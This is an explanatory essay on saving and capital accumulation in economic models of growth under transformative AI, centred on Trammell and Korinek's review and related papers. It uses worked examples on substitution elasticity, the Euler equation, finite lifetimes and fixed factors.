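# Saving and Capital Accumulation in Trammell and Korinek's Review of Growth under Transformative AI

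## What does the review say, and why does growth depend on saving?

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. In industrialized countries, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for about two centuries, and workers have received a roughly constant share of output as wages. The economist Nicholas Kaldor described both regularities in 1957, and much of growth theory since has taken them as given. Artificial intelligence (AI) could end both if it let machines do most human work, and economists have built various models to work out how. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys these models and restates them in a common notation.

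Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford University, and Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. Their review began as Trammell and Korinek (2020), a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They wrote it for readers who can follow some mathematics but may never have studied economics. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, issued a new text in October 2023 and a much shorter rewrite in September 2025. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the review in 2026.

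Trammell and Korinek's main conclusion is firmer in 2025 than it was in 2023. If AI automates the production of goods, so that machines can make more machines, growth speeds up dramatically and the share of output paid as wages falls toward zero. Automating research alone might not be enough to cause this, but it would make it happen sooner. Wages themselves could rise or fall. These claims are about the long run. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), has a separate model for the next few years. In its most modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

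The versions also differ in how they treat saving. Section 3.5 of the 2023 text has one model in which better machines give people a reason to start saving and another in which automation shifts income away from savers, so that output falls. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek replace these models with a short general argument that, under common assumptions about preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop explosive growth, meaning growth whose yearly rate rises without bound. Most of the review treats the amount of saving as fixed, and it is easiest to see why saving matters in that case.

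### Capital, saving and substitution

Capital (K) is everything that people can produce and accumulate for use in production. A bakery's capital includes its ovens, building, computer and any robot that kneads the dough. The saving rate (s) is the share of output that people invest in new capital instead of consuming. A country that produces output worth 100 and invests 20 of it in new machines and buildings has a saving rate of 0.20. The labor share is the fraction of output paid as wages, historically about two thirds in developed countries.

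The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input replaces another. If renting machines becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to hiring workers, and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 2 percent more, σ is 2. Economists call the two inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. Trammell and Korinek give everyday examples in the 2020 version. Left shoes do not replace right shoes at all, so their elasticity is zero. Food and other goods replace each other poorly, so when food was scarce, its sellers could charge so much that people spent a larger share of their incomes on it. Handmade and factory-made goods replace each other well, so people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory goods when those became plentiful.

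The reasoning from the food and factory cases applies directly to capital and labor, with capital as the input that keeps getting more plentiful. This growing abundance lowers capital's share of income if capital and labor are gross complements and raises it if they are gross substitutes.

### Why accumulation alone runs out

A baker with one oven gains a good deal from a second and very little from a tenth. The review captures this with a production function whose elasticity of substitution is constant:

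Y = [(AK)^r + (BL)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, and L is the number of workers. B is labor-augmenting technology, or whatever lets each worker do more. A is the productivity of capital, meaning output per unit of capital per year once capital can do all the work.

When σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/AK + 1/BL). If effective labor BL is fixed at 100 and effective capital AK is also 100, output is 50. Ten times as much capital raises output to 91, and a hundred times as much raises it to 99. Output stays below 100 however much capital is added, because labor is the bottleneck. Raising A does not remove this limit, since it only makes a given stock of machines count as a larger one.

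Growth in B raises the ceiling. Under complementarity, long-run growth in output per person therefore comes from labor-augmenting technology, which has improved by about 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. People must still invest enough for the stock of machines to grow as fast as effective labor, a requirement that Trammell and Korinek call "sufficient saving". Beyond that point, a higher saving rate makes the economy richer at every date but does not raise its long-run growth rate.

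### What changes when capital can replace labor

The new capital added each year is sY, so capital grows at the rate sY/K, the saving rate times output per unit of capital. This ignores depreciation, as most of the 2023 text does, and holds population constant. For a given saving rate, the growth rate of capital depends on how Y/K changes as capital accumulates.

When σ is below one, output is always less than both AK and BL. So Y/K can never exceed A, capital can never grow faster than sA, and output cannot grow faster than BL for long. If sA is larger than g, the growth rate of labor-augmenting technology, capital grows faster than effective labor for a while. Extra machines then add less and less output, and Y/K falls until capital is also growing at g. If sA is smaller than g, machines are the scarce input, Y/K rises toward A, and the economy's growth rate approaches sA. Long-run growth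 is therefore the smaller of sA and g.

When σ is above one, both inequalities flip. Output always exceeds both AK and BL, because either input can produce something without the other. Y/K therefore never drops below A, however much capital people accumulate, so capital always grows at a rate of at least sA. Long-run growth is now the larger of sA and g. If sA is larger, capital comes to dominate production and growth settles at sA. Otherwise, technology keeps the economy growing at g. Trammell and Korinek credit this result to a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who asked what would follow if AI raised σ from below one to above it.

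If s = 0.20, A = 0.30 and g = 2 percent, then sA is 6 percent. The change raises the economy's growth rate from 2 percent a year to 6 percent and shortens its doubling time from about 35 years to about 12. The faster growth continues even if technology does not improve. The table applies the same rule to other saving rates.

| Saving rate | Long-run growth, σ below one | Long-run growth, σ above one |
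|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 2% | 3% |
| 20% | 2% | 6% |
| 40% | 2% | 12% |

The threshold is a saving rate of 6.7 percent, where sA equals g. Saving more than that does not raise long-run growth if capital and labor are complements, but if they are substitutes, growth above the threshold is proportional to the saving rate.

The formulas leave out wear, which can reduce growth substantially. If 4 percent of the capital stock wore out each year, the 6 percent growth rate would fall to 2 percent, and substitution would add nothing at these values. The large accelerations in this literature require a high A as well as a σ above one. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, for the case where machines replace workers perfectly. If A is 0.30, a machine needs more than three years to build another like it. If A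 is 1.0, a saving rate of 20 percent would give 20 percent growth before wear.

The labor share falls toward zero on this path, but wages don't have to fall. As long as capital is an imperfect substitute for labor, more capital makes each worker somewhat more productive. With σ = 2 and the numbers above, output eventually grows at 6 percent and wages at 4 percent. Wages stop gaining from capital accumulation only when machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

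Growth has been steady so far because A was fixed. If A keeps rising, so does sA, and growth becomes explosive. For example, if A starts at 0.30 and rises by 2 percent a year, capital grows at 6 percent now, 12 percent in 35 years and 24 percent in 70. The growth rate is finite at every date but has no upper limit. If capital and labor were complements, the same improvement in A would do almost nothing for long-run growth, and it would raise the labor share because effective capital would be more abundant.

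This rule assumes that the saving rate, s, is fixed and that there are no fixed factors such as land and minerals. Saving rates in developed countries have been roughly constant for a century, but ordinary investments did not return 30 percent a year during that time, and people might save more or less if they did. Fixed factors might slow growth even where labor no longer does.

### Growth without substitution across the whole economy

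Growth driven by capital does not strictly require σ above one, although the rule seems to imply that it does. Only the production of capital has to be free of the labor bottleneck.

Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray built a model of this kind, which Trammell and Korinek simplify in the 2023 text. Machines and labor are gross complements both in making final goods and in making robots. Robots can supply the labor, but they are worse at making robots than people are. Suppose machines are plentiful and a robot does half as much work as a person in making robots. If an extra worker yields 1.5 robots, building robots is profitable, but an extra robot yields only 0.75 of a robot. People remain the bottleneck, so output rises to a higher ceiling and stops growing. If an extra worker yields three robots, a robot yields 1.5, which is more than it uses up. Robots then take over part of the work of making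 robots, and output grows indefinitely at a rate proportional to saving, without technical progress. Mookherjee and Ray call this threshold the von Neumann singularity condition, after John von Neumann's work on self-replicating automata. Once it holds, human wages stay flat and the human share of income goes to zero.

In a simpler case in the revision, capital produces more capital without labor, growing at sA before wear, while consumption goods require both capital and labor, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas form). If capital's exponent in making consumption goods is one third, the running example gives 6 percent growth in capital and 2 percent in consumption. The labor share in consumption goods stays at two thirds. If A rises, consumption growth becomes explosive too, still with a constant labor share. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because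 if the elasticity is even slightly below one, labor again limits consumption, however many machines there are.

A more recent challenge comes from Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and either capital or labor can do each one. Doing a task generates data, which make capital better at it and never wear out. If the capital stock is fixed, the share of tasks left to labor shrinks only very slowly. Once households can also save, capital and data accumulation reinforce each other, because more capital means more output, more output means more data, and more data raise A. Farboodi and colleagues prove that there is an optimal path on which output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns.

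They present this as a departure from Nordhaus and from Trammell and Korinek, who tie capital-driven growth to gross substitution. The difference is real but narrower than they suggest. At any given moment, capital and labor in their economy may well be complements, in which case an estimate of σ would be below one. Yet within any single task the two are perfect substitutes from the start, and labor keeps a task only while it is cheaper. As data and capital accumulate, capital takes over practically every task, and substitution in the economy as a whole comes to reflect the perfect substitution within tasks. The model is better read as an account of how an economy could move from low to high substitution by itself, which would make today's σ a poor guide to the future.

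### The evidence on substitution

Today's σ is almost certainly below one. The most thorough review is *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022), which collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average is 0.9, close enough to one to explain why so many economists use the Cobb-Douglas form. But the imprecise studies tend to err high, when they should err high and low about equally often, which suggests that researchers publish large estimates more readily than small ones. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5, and giving more weight to the better methods lowers it to 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. Gechert and colleagues grant that which methods are better is partly a matter of taste, but two fairly mild preferences about method are enough to reach 0.3.

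Nordhaus instead looked for the effects each change would have. If substitution were already driving growth, the growth rate and capital's share of income should both be rising. If the change were coming through what people buy, a growing share of income should be going to computer-produced goods. On balance, he found no support for either as of 2020. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek mention unpublished work in which one of them extended the tests to 2025 and reached the same conclusion. He also examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little sign that capital goods had begun to drive their own growth.

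Newer research separates kinds of capital, and its results are less settled. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, uses data from a panel of European countries and finds that computing and communications equipment, taken together with intellectual property such as software, is a gross substitute for labor, while traditional capital is a complement. The elasticity of substitution between labor and all capital combined is below one but rising. This last result is fragile, because the draft of the same paper, Jerbashian (2024), put that elasticity above one. In the draft's nine countries, the substitutable capital made up only about 5 percent of the capital stock.

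In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find that the share of US income going to software capital has risen steeply since 2017, which is consistent with gross substitution. However, most of the rise occurred in the industries that produce software, and the share rose only modestly in the rest of the economy. Part of this gap may be due to accounting, since firms that rent software through the cloud record the cost as a current expense and not as capital.

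This evidence may reveal little about advanced AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an American estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 but notes that it describes traditional capital, not AI. Trammell and Korinek also point out in the 2023 text that machines might already be perfect substitutes for workers but too expensive to use, which better data would not reveal. A robot that could do everything a worker does, at ten times the worker's wage, would not show up in the statistics because nobody would buy it. Estimates of σ would stay low until machines became cheaper than the workers they could replace, or until wages rose enough to make the machines worth building.

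## How much would people save if machines could replace labor?

The rule that capital grows at sA takes the saving rate as given. But A also sets the return on capital, and people would respond to a higher return when choosing how much to save. The easiest case to analyze is a single saver who lives forever, owns the capital and earns whatever it produces. Finite lives and fixed factors such as land can overturn some of the results.

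### When saving begins to pay

In the 2023 text, Trammell and Korinek use a model by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz to show that better machines can start growth by giving people a reason to save. In the model, machines are perfect substitutes for workers and wear out completely after one period. The economy begins with no machines, so each person produces and consumes B. Someone who gives up one unit of consumption to build a machine gets A units in the next period. People weight well-being one period ahead by a discount factor β, so building the machine is worthwhile if A exceeds 1/β, which is about 1.04 when β is 0.96.

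Below the threshold, nobody saves and output per person stays at B. Above it, people save if they are patient enough, and in the long run capital and output grow at sA − 1 per period, where the 1 accounts for machines wearing out. An improvement in A therefore raises growth both because each machine produces more and because people start building machines. Wages stay at B in both cases.

An improvement that only just crosses the threshold produces very little growth. If η = 1, the saver eventually invests a fraction β of output, and growth is βA − 1. That gives growth of 0.8 percent per period when A is 1.05 and 5.6 percent when A is 1.10.

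### How fast the saver lets consumption grow

When machines last longer than one period, the same reasoning gives a growth rate for consumption. Suppose the saver invests one more unit of output for a year. After wear, the unit earns A − δ. Against this, she discounts next year's well-being by ρ. She will also be richer next year, so extra consumption will be worth less to her, by about η percent for every 1 percent that her consumption has grown. She has no reason to change her plan when the return just covers both losses:

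A − δ = ρ + ηg, so g = (A − ρ − δ)/η.

Economists call this condition the Euler equation. Consumption grows only if A − δ exceeds ρ. If capital wears out completely each period (δ = 1), this is equivalent to A > 1/β.

The smoothing parameter η determines how strongly a saver responds to expected growth in her consumption. Doubling her consumption cuts the value of an extra unit to a quarter if η is 2, and to a sixteenth if η is 4. A saver with a high η who expects to be rich later would therefore rather consume some of that wealth now.

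Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the Euler equation to work out saving after full automation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can perform every task that humans can. Once machines vastly outnumber workers, output is close to AK and capital grows at sA − δ. On a steady path, capital and consumption grow at the same rate, so sA − δ must equal (A − ρ − δ)/η. Solving for s gives the long-run saving rate:

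s = (A − ρ − δ + ηδ)/(Aη).

Trammell and Korinek's simulations set A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2. The economy then grows at 18 percent a year, and the saver invests 56 percent of output. Replacing worn-out capital takes 20 percent of output, and the other 36 percent adds to the capital stock.

Saving is much lower at the start of the simulations. Korinek and Suh choose an initial capital stock of 4.6 and an initial share of automated tasks of 61 percent, so that wages are 66 percent of output. Output is then about 2.14 a year and wear is 0.46, so replacing worn-out capital takes about 21.5 percent of output. If people kept saving 21.5 percent after full automation, long-run growth would be 0.215 × 0.5 − 0.1, or less than 1 percent a year. Nearly all of the 18 percent long-run growth therefore comes from people choosing to save more.

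It also depends heavily on A, for which Korinek and Suh describe 0.5 as a standard value. In many growth models A mainly sets the units of output, but here it is also the yearly return on capital, before depreciation, in an economy that no longer needs workers. Today's data provide little evidence about that return. The table applies their formulas to other values of A, keeping ρ at 0.04 and δ at 0.1.

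| A | Growth, η = 2 | Saving, η = 2 | Growth, η = 4 | Saving, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 60% | 4% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 56% | 9% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 53% | 22% | 32% |
| 2.0 | 93% | 52% | 47% | 28% |

Doubling η from 2 to 4 halves growth but cuts saving by less than half, because the saver still has to replace worn-out machines.

Korinek and Suh call η "the elasticity of intertemporal substitution", but it is the inverse of that elasticity. Their algebra is right, and their list of parameters correctly describes η as a measure of risk aversion. But a reader who took the label literally and set η to an elasticity of 0.5 would get 72 percent growth and a saving rate of 164 percent.

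### Could saving fall fast enough to stop explosive growth?

In the table, saving falls as A rises, but growth still rises. In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek argue that growth also keeps rising if A never stops rising, because saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent this. Their argument applies to any η that is constant, or at least bounded.

Their argument starts from the return on an investment held for many years. If A grows at a constant rate g_A and machines do not wear out, one unit invested today is worth

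R = exp[(A₀/g_A)(e^(g_A·t) − 1)]

after t years, where A₀ is today's value of A. This is an exponential inside an exponential. By the Euler equation, consumption grows over the same period by a factor of e^(−ρt/η) × R^(1/η). Impatience contributes only an ordinary exponential, which R eventually overwhelms. Taking the root 1/η slows the process but does not change its character.

If A starts at 0.30 and rises by 2 percent a year, with η = 2, ρ = 0.04 and no depreciation, consumption grows at (0.30 − 0.04)/2, or 13 percent, in the first year. Its annual growth rate reaches 28 percent after 35 years and 58 percent after 70. If η varied but never exceeded 10, the growth rate would still be at least a tenth of A − ρ, which rises without limit.

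Suppose a saver's η is constant and above one. Once A is large, impatience and wear hardly matter, so she wants consumption to grow at about A/η. Capital grows at about sA, where s is her saving rate, and the two growth rates match when s = 1/η. Her saving rate therefore tends to 50 percent if η is 2, 25 percent if it is 4 and 10 percent if it is 10. She may well save a smaller share of output than people do today, but the share stops falling while A keeps rising, so growth speeds up. To hold growth steady, people would have to halve their saving rate every time A doubled.

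The argument needs qualifying if η is below one. The Euler equation would then require consumption to grow at a rate above A, but capital could not grow that fast even if the saver consumed nothing, so no feasible plan satisfies the equation. The underlying problem is that lifetime utility can be infinite under many different plans, so the model does not identify a best one. This can happen even when A is fixed, as the saving rate of 164 percent illustrates. It gives little reason to expect growth to stop, since such a saver always gains by postponing consumption further.

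### What if people lose interest in consuming more?

Trammell and Korinek allow one exception, which is that explosive growth fails if η rises without limit and "sufficiently quickly" as people get richer. They do not say how quickly, but a standard utility function gives an idea. The results below are calculations from the Euler equation and do not appear in the revision.

If utility is −exp(−θc), where c is consumption and θ is a positive constant, then η equals θc and rises in proportion to consumption. The Euler equation then gives a yearly increase in consumption of (A − ρ − δ)/θ, which is the same absolute amount every year if A is fixed. With Korinek and Suh's values, and with consumption starting at 1 and η at 2, consumption grows by 18 percent in the first year. The growth rate falls to 6.4 percent after ten years and 1.8 percent after fifty. Saving falls toward 20 percent of output,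 which is just enough to replace worn-out machines.

If A rises by 2 percent a year instead, consumption growth eventually settles at 2 percent a year. The saver stops adding to the capital stock and consumes what the improved machines produce. The economy then grows no faster than it did in the twentieth century, even though machines can do all the work and keep getting better.

A rising η prevents explosive growth only if it rises roughly as fast as some power of consumption. If η rose in proportion to the square root of consumption, for example, growth would settle at 4 percent, twice the growth rate of A. If η rose only with the logarithm of consumption, growth would still be explosive, even though η would have no upper limit.

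That is a strong assumption about preferences. In the example with exponential utility, someone whose consumption has grown tenfold has an η of 20, and consuming another 10 percent cuts the value of an extra unit by 86 percent. History also gives some reason to doubt it. When consumption grows at 2 percent a year, savers require a return of ρ plus 2 percent times η. If η had risen in proportion to consumption, the second term would have doubled about every 35 years, but returns on capital show no such trend. However, the past covers only a narrow range of incomes, and people might behave differently at a hundred times today's consumption.

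### Saving when research is automated too

So far A has been fixed or has risen at a constant rate. If machines also do research, more capital raises A, a higher A raises output, and part of the extra output becomes capital. This loop can produce a singularity, in which output approaches infinity at a finite date.

Korinek and Suh's Proposition 11 states that a singularity follows if a certain ratio exceeds a threshold. The ratio is the share of research tasks that machines can do divided by the share of production tasks that still require people. The threshold measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. One estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite implies a threshold of about 3, if doubling all research inputs doubles the flow of new ideas, as it does in Korinek and Suh's model. With half of research tasks automated, machines would then have to take over more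 than five sixths of production tasks to meet the condition.

The saving rate does not appear in this condition. The proof assumes that people save a constant positive share of output, that the division of capital between production and research is also constant, and that nothing wears out. Under these assumptions, the saving rate affects how fast capital accumulates but not how strongly each round of growth feeds the next, so a lower rate delays the singularity but does not prevent it. Halving the saving rate at most doubles the wait, because it halves the speed of accumulation at any given level of capital and technology but does not change the pace of research at that level.

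People who choose how much to save might not keep to the constant saving rate assumed so far. Korinek and Suh also simulate households that save optimally. Growth again accelerates, and the singularity comes shortly after year ten, but the simulation covers only one set of parameter values. Households also choose how much to save in Farboodi and colleagues' model of automation through data, and the proof that output becomes infinite at a finite date holds even when capital wears out quickly.

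### Would saving rise or fall from today's level?

These results concern the long run. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that saving could move either way in the nearer term. It could rise because AI makes investment more productive and may concentrate wealth among people who save a lot, or fall because people who expect to be richer want to consume more now.

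Erdil and Besiroglu leave this question open because rapid growth in their model does not require unusual saving. They estimate that computing hardware able to do one person's work would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough for output to grow by 30 percent a year, the rate they call explosive. If about 30 percent of capital wore out each year, the required saving rate would double to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

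The 20 percent figure is sensitive to the cost of hardware. It assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second. If it took 10^16, a high-end estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu also mention, their formula would require people to save all of their output. But they also estimate that hardware prices halve roughly every 2.5 years. After ten years at that pace, the required saving rate would fall from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

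The Euler equation suggests consumption smoothing is unlikely to be the obstacle in their case. If capital does not depreciate, growth of 30 percent from a saving rate of 20 percent implies that A is 1.5. A long-lived saver with ρ = 0.04 would then save about 49 percent of output if η were 2. She would save less than 20 percent only if η exceeded about 4.9.

### Saving before the machines arrive

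People might also change their saving in advance if they expect AI to replace labor but do not know when. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models identical households in this position. When the AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 percent a year to 30 percent, and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labor stays the same, but its income goes to whoever controls the AI. In the main version of the model, each household gets a share of the AI labor in proportion to its wealth on the day the AI arrives.

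This gives households a second reason to save, because wealth buys a claim on future labor income. Maresca solves the model with two sets of forecasts for the arrival date, one based on the views of the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on the forecasting site Metaculus. One-year interest rates start at 9.9 percent under the Cotra forecasts and 16.3 percent under the Metaculus forecasts. If every household gets an equal share of AI labor regardless of wealth, rates start at about 3 percent. Households begin by saving around 80 percent of output when they compete for AI labor, but without that competition saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, as households consume part of the capital stock.

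The negative saving differs from the earlier results because growth has a different source. In Korinek and Suh's model, consumption can keep growing after full automation only if people accumulate capital. In Maresca's model, rapid productivity growth occurs whether or not anyone has saved, so households that expect it can consume more beforehand.

Competition also pushes the interest rate above the productive return on capital. As households accumulate capital, its productive return falls, but they keep holding it because it also brings a claim on AI labor. Lenders give up that claim, so they require a higher interest rate to compensate. Since all households are identical and save equally, none gains a larger share of the AI labor. Maresca compares the outcome to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all agreed to save less.

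Maresca concedes that the saving rates are extreme and expects that borrowing limits, differing beliefs and more gradual automation would moderate them. A more basic objection is that high saving may not be wasteful. Savings pay for data centers and other AI infrastructure, which could let people enjoy the technology and the higher consumption it brings sooner. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that investment does not affect the probability of the technology arriving in each year, a simplification Maresca acknowledges.

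The fixed supply of AI labor may matter even more. In the model, AI labor earns 64 percent of output forever because nobody can build more of it, and households compete for this income. In most of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, people can build more machines whenever it is profitable. A household that arrived with little wealth could then add AI workers later, and competition from new machines would keep any machine from earning much more than it cost to build. Households would therefore have far less reason to save 80 percent of output in advance.

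## When would saving fall too low to sustain growth?

The saver in the last section owns the capital, collects its income and lives forever. But real savers die, and many people start adult life with only their wages to save from. If automation lowers wages, the people whose saving the economy relies on may earn too little to save what growth requires. Even a saver who lives forever will stop accumulating capital if a scarce input such as land lowers the return on it far enough.

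### When robots take income from savers

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, made the first argument with an overlapping-generations model, which Trammell and Korinek simplify in the 2023 text. People live for two periods. The young work and save half their wages. The old own all the capital and consume both its income and the capital itself. Output is the square root of the product of equipment and labor services. Owners can use capital as equipment or as robots, which supply labor services alongside people, and they divide it so that both uses earn the same return.

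Suppose there is one unit of human labor, and a unit of capital used as robots does the work of 25 units of labor. The wage is 1/(2√25), or 0.100, so the young save 0.050, which becomes the next period's capital. Robot productivity then rises permanently from 25 to 36.

| | Before | First period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Capital | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| Return per unit of capital | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
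| Output | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.208 |

Output rises for one period, but the income of the old rises by more than output does, and wages fall by a sixth. The young therefore save a sixth less, and the next generation works with a sixth less capital. Each unit of capital now earns a fifth more, which exactly offsets the smaller stock. Capital income returns to 0.125, and output is below its original level by the amount that wages have fallen.

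Because η = 1, the higher return does not lead the young to save a larger share of their wages. It makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets them fund the same consumption in old age with less saving, and the two effects cancel.

The drop in output is a less robust result than the harm to later generations, because it depends on giving equipment and labor services equal weight. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's own example, young workers also invest in skills, and machines become ten times as productive. The wage of unskilled workers immediately falls from 5.10 to 2.53, and everyone is worse off except the generation that already owned the machines, yet output ends up higher. Sachs and Kotlikoff give the exponent on unskilled work, by people or machines, as 0.5, but the wages they report fit 0.6. With 0.6, long-run output rises from about 18 to 23, whereas with 0.5 it would fall from 17.5 to 14.

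Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that better robots are more likely to harm later generations when the saving rate is low. In some cases, a small improvement in robots makes those generations worse off, while a large one makes them better off.

### Why a high return may not be enough

Finite lives can stop growth even if machines leave wages unchanged. Suppose machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so that Y = AK + BL, with one worker in each generation. The wage is B regardless of the capital stock, and the young save half of it, so capital in the next period is always B/2. Doubling A raises output once, and then growth returns to zero. Even if the young saved their entire wage, capital could never exceed B. A long-lived saver with the same technology and a high enough A would keep accumulating capital forever.

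Each generation in this model has to buy the whole capital stock from the previous one out of its wages. Jones and Manuelli proved in *Finite Lifetimes and Growth* (1992) that long-run growth is zero in every model of this kind with a single production sector and no increasing returns. Imperfect substitution between capital and labor doesn't raise wages fast enough to sustain growth. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, wages eventually rise only with the square root of capital, so a hundredfold increase in capital raises wages about tenfold, which is too little for the young to buy the larger capital stock.

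In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek argue that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop explosive growth, but they follow one investor from today to any later date. Their argument therefore does not cover the Sachs and Kotlikoff model, which they cite just before making it. When lives are finite, a person's consumption can grow very fast between youth and old age, but the next generation starts again from its wage. If A rises by 2 percent a year in the example with perfect substitutes, the young's saving as a share of output roughly halves each time A doubles. Output growth then settles at 2 percent a year, or at 4 percent if σ is 2.

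Jones and Manuelli also found that growth can continue without a change in who saves. If a separate sector makes capital goods and their price falls fast enough, the young can buy ever more capital with the same wages. This can happen in the revision's case where capital alone produces more capital, and consumption goods have a Cobb-Douglas production function. The amount of capital a worker's wage can buy then grows in proportion to the capital stock, so growth can continue if A is high enough.

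### Who saves, and what happens to their wealth?

In these models wage earners do all the saving, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, object that most regular wage earners in the United States live paycheck to paycheck. They assume instead that capital owners save and ordinary workers do not. Automation then shifts income toward savers. In their simulations, it raises long-run income per person by 30 to 240 percent but makes inequality much worse. Trammell and Korinek agree in the 2023 text that, given who saves today, the shift in income should if anything speed up growth.

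What owners do with their wealth at the end of their lives matters just as much. If a retired owner spends everything before dying, the next generation has to buy the capital out of wages, however much she saved earlier. If she leaves her wealth to her children and cares about their well-being as much as her own, the family behaves like the saver who lives forever.

Growth may not even require people to intend a bequest. *Effects of uncertain lifetime and annuity insurance on capital accumulation and growth* (Fuster, 1998) models an economy in which some people die before they can spend their savings, and their children inherit the savings. In the long run, capital is multiplied each generation by the product of the gross return on capital, the share of people who die early, and the share of wealth that the young save. If half die early, η = 1, and people do not discount the future, the young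 save a third of their wealth. Capital then grows if an investment grows more than sixfold over a generation. Over thirty years, that takes a return of about 6 percent a year, far below the returns in most of the examples of full automation.

Annuities, which pay an income until death in exchange for a person's savings, would eliminate these accidental bequests and bring growth back to zero. Fuster shows that growth can survive even with annuities if people always have some chance of living another period, since they then never plan to spend all their wealth. Accidental bequests also concentrate wealth in the few families that have inherited many times in a row, because wages grow more slowly than capital and people who inherit nothing therefore own a shrinking share.

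Governments could also move income to the young. In the example with perfect substitutes, suppose the government taxes a fraction τ of capital's output and gives the revenue to the young. They save half of B + τAK, so capital can grow without limit if τA exceeds 2. If A is 10 per generation, a 30 percent tax makes capital grow by about half each generation. Without the tax, it would not grow. A tax on capital income can therefore raise growth, although Jones and Manuelli find that a high enough rate lowers it. Trammell and Korinek suggest investment subsidies as an alternative. Sachs and Kotlikoff argue that sharing the first owners' windfall with later generations could leave every generation better off.

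### A simulation with many countries and ages

Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, combine lifetimes, taxes and international investment in a single model with 17 regions and people of every age up to 100. In the main scenario, automation reduces labor's share of US income ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share rises from about 34 percent today to 60 percent in 2060.

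People expect to be richer, so they run down their savings, while firms want to invest more. Interest rates rise sharply, and until the middle of the century the world accumulates capital more slowly than it would have without AI. US output is still 75 percent above the baseline in 2050 (the summary gives 71 percent), because investment flows to the countries that adopt the technology first. World output is almost unchanged that year. China has cheaper labor and faces the same high interest rates, so it does not adopt the most advanced technology until 2046. After mid-century, higher productivity outweighs the early shortage of saving, and capital accumulates faster.

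Trammell and Korinek group this simulation with the models in which retirees hold most of the capital. But the early drop in saving that Benzell and Ye describe comes from anticipation, which would affect long-lived savers too. The simulation also stops well short of full automation, since labor still earns 40 percent of US income in 2060. It is therefore better evidence about a transition than about whether growth can last.

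Benzell and Ye also test a policy that makes young Americans outside the top 4 percent of earners save more, adding 10 percent of GDP to their savings by 2030. The policy lowers US output by 0.5 percent in 2050 and 5 percent in 2100. The extra savings spread across the world capital market, where they make little difference. Meanwhile, the taxes that pay for the policy and a fall in low-skilled work reduce output at home. The United States would gain more if every country did the same. This is a serious problem for subsidizing saving in one country, but less so for worldwide transfers.

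### When land or minerals run short

A fixed factor can end growth even if everyone lives forever. Korinek and Suh add one, M, to their model of full automation, so output becomes A(K + L)^α × M^(1−α). The fixed factor earns a share 1 − α of output, which they set at 10 percent as an illustration. At that share, a tenfold increase in capital lowers the return on capital by about a fifth.

By the Euler equation, consumption stops growing when the return on capital falls to ρ + δ. People then replace worn-out machines but add no more. This is Korinek and Suh's Proposition 10, which assumes that A is constant.

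Growth may continue for a very long time before it stops. With M = 1, Korinek and Suh's other values, and a fixed factor that earns 10 percent of output, growth stops when the return on capital falls to 14 percent. By then capital has grown from 4.6 to about 118,000, and output is thousands of times its initial level. If the fixed factor earned 20 percent of output, capital would stop growing at about 190, and at 30 percent it would stop at about 20. When growth ends in the 10 percent case, people still invest 64 percent of output, all of it to replace worn-out capital, so a reluctance to save is not what stops growth.

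Technical progress changes the outcome. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek let A rise at a constant rate g_A and call the fixed factor land. In the long run, capital grows as fast as output, so output growth g equals g_A plus capital's share times g. Rearranging gives

g = g_A / (1 − capital's share).

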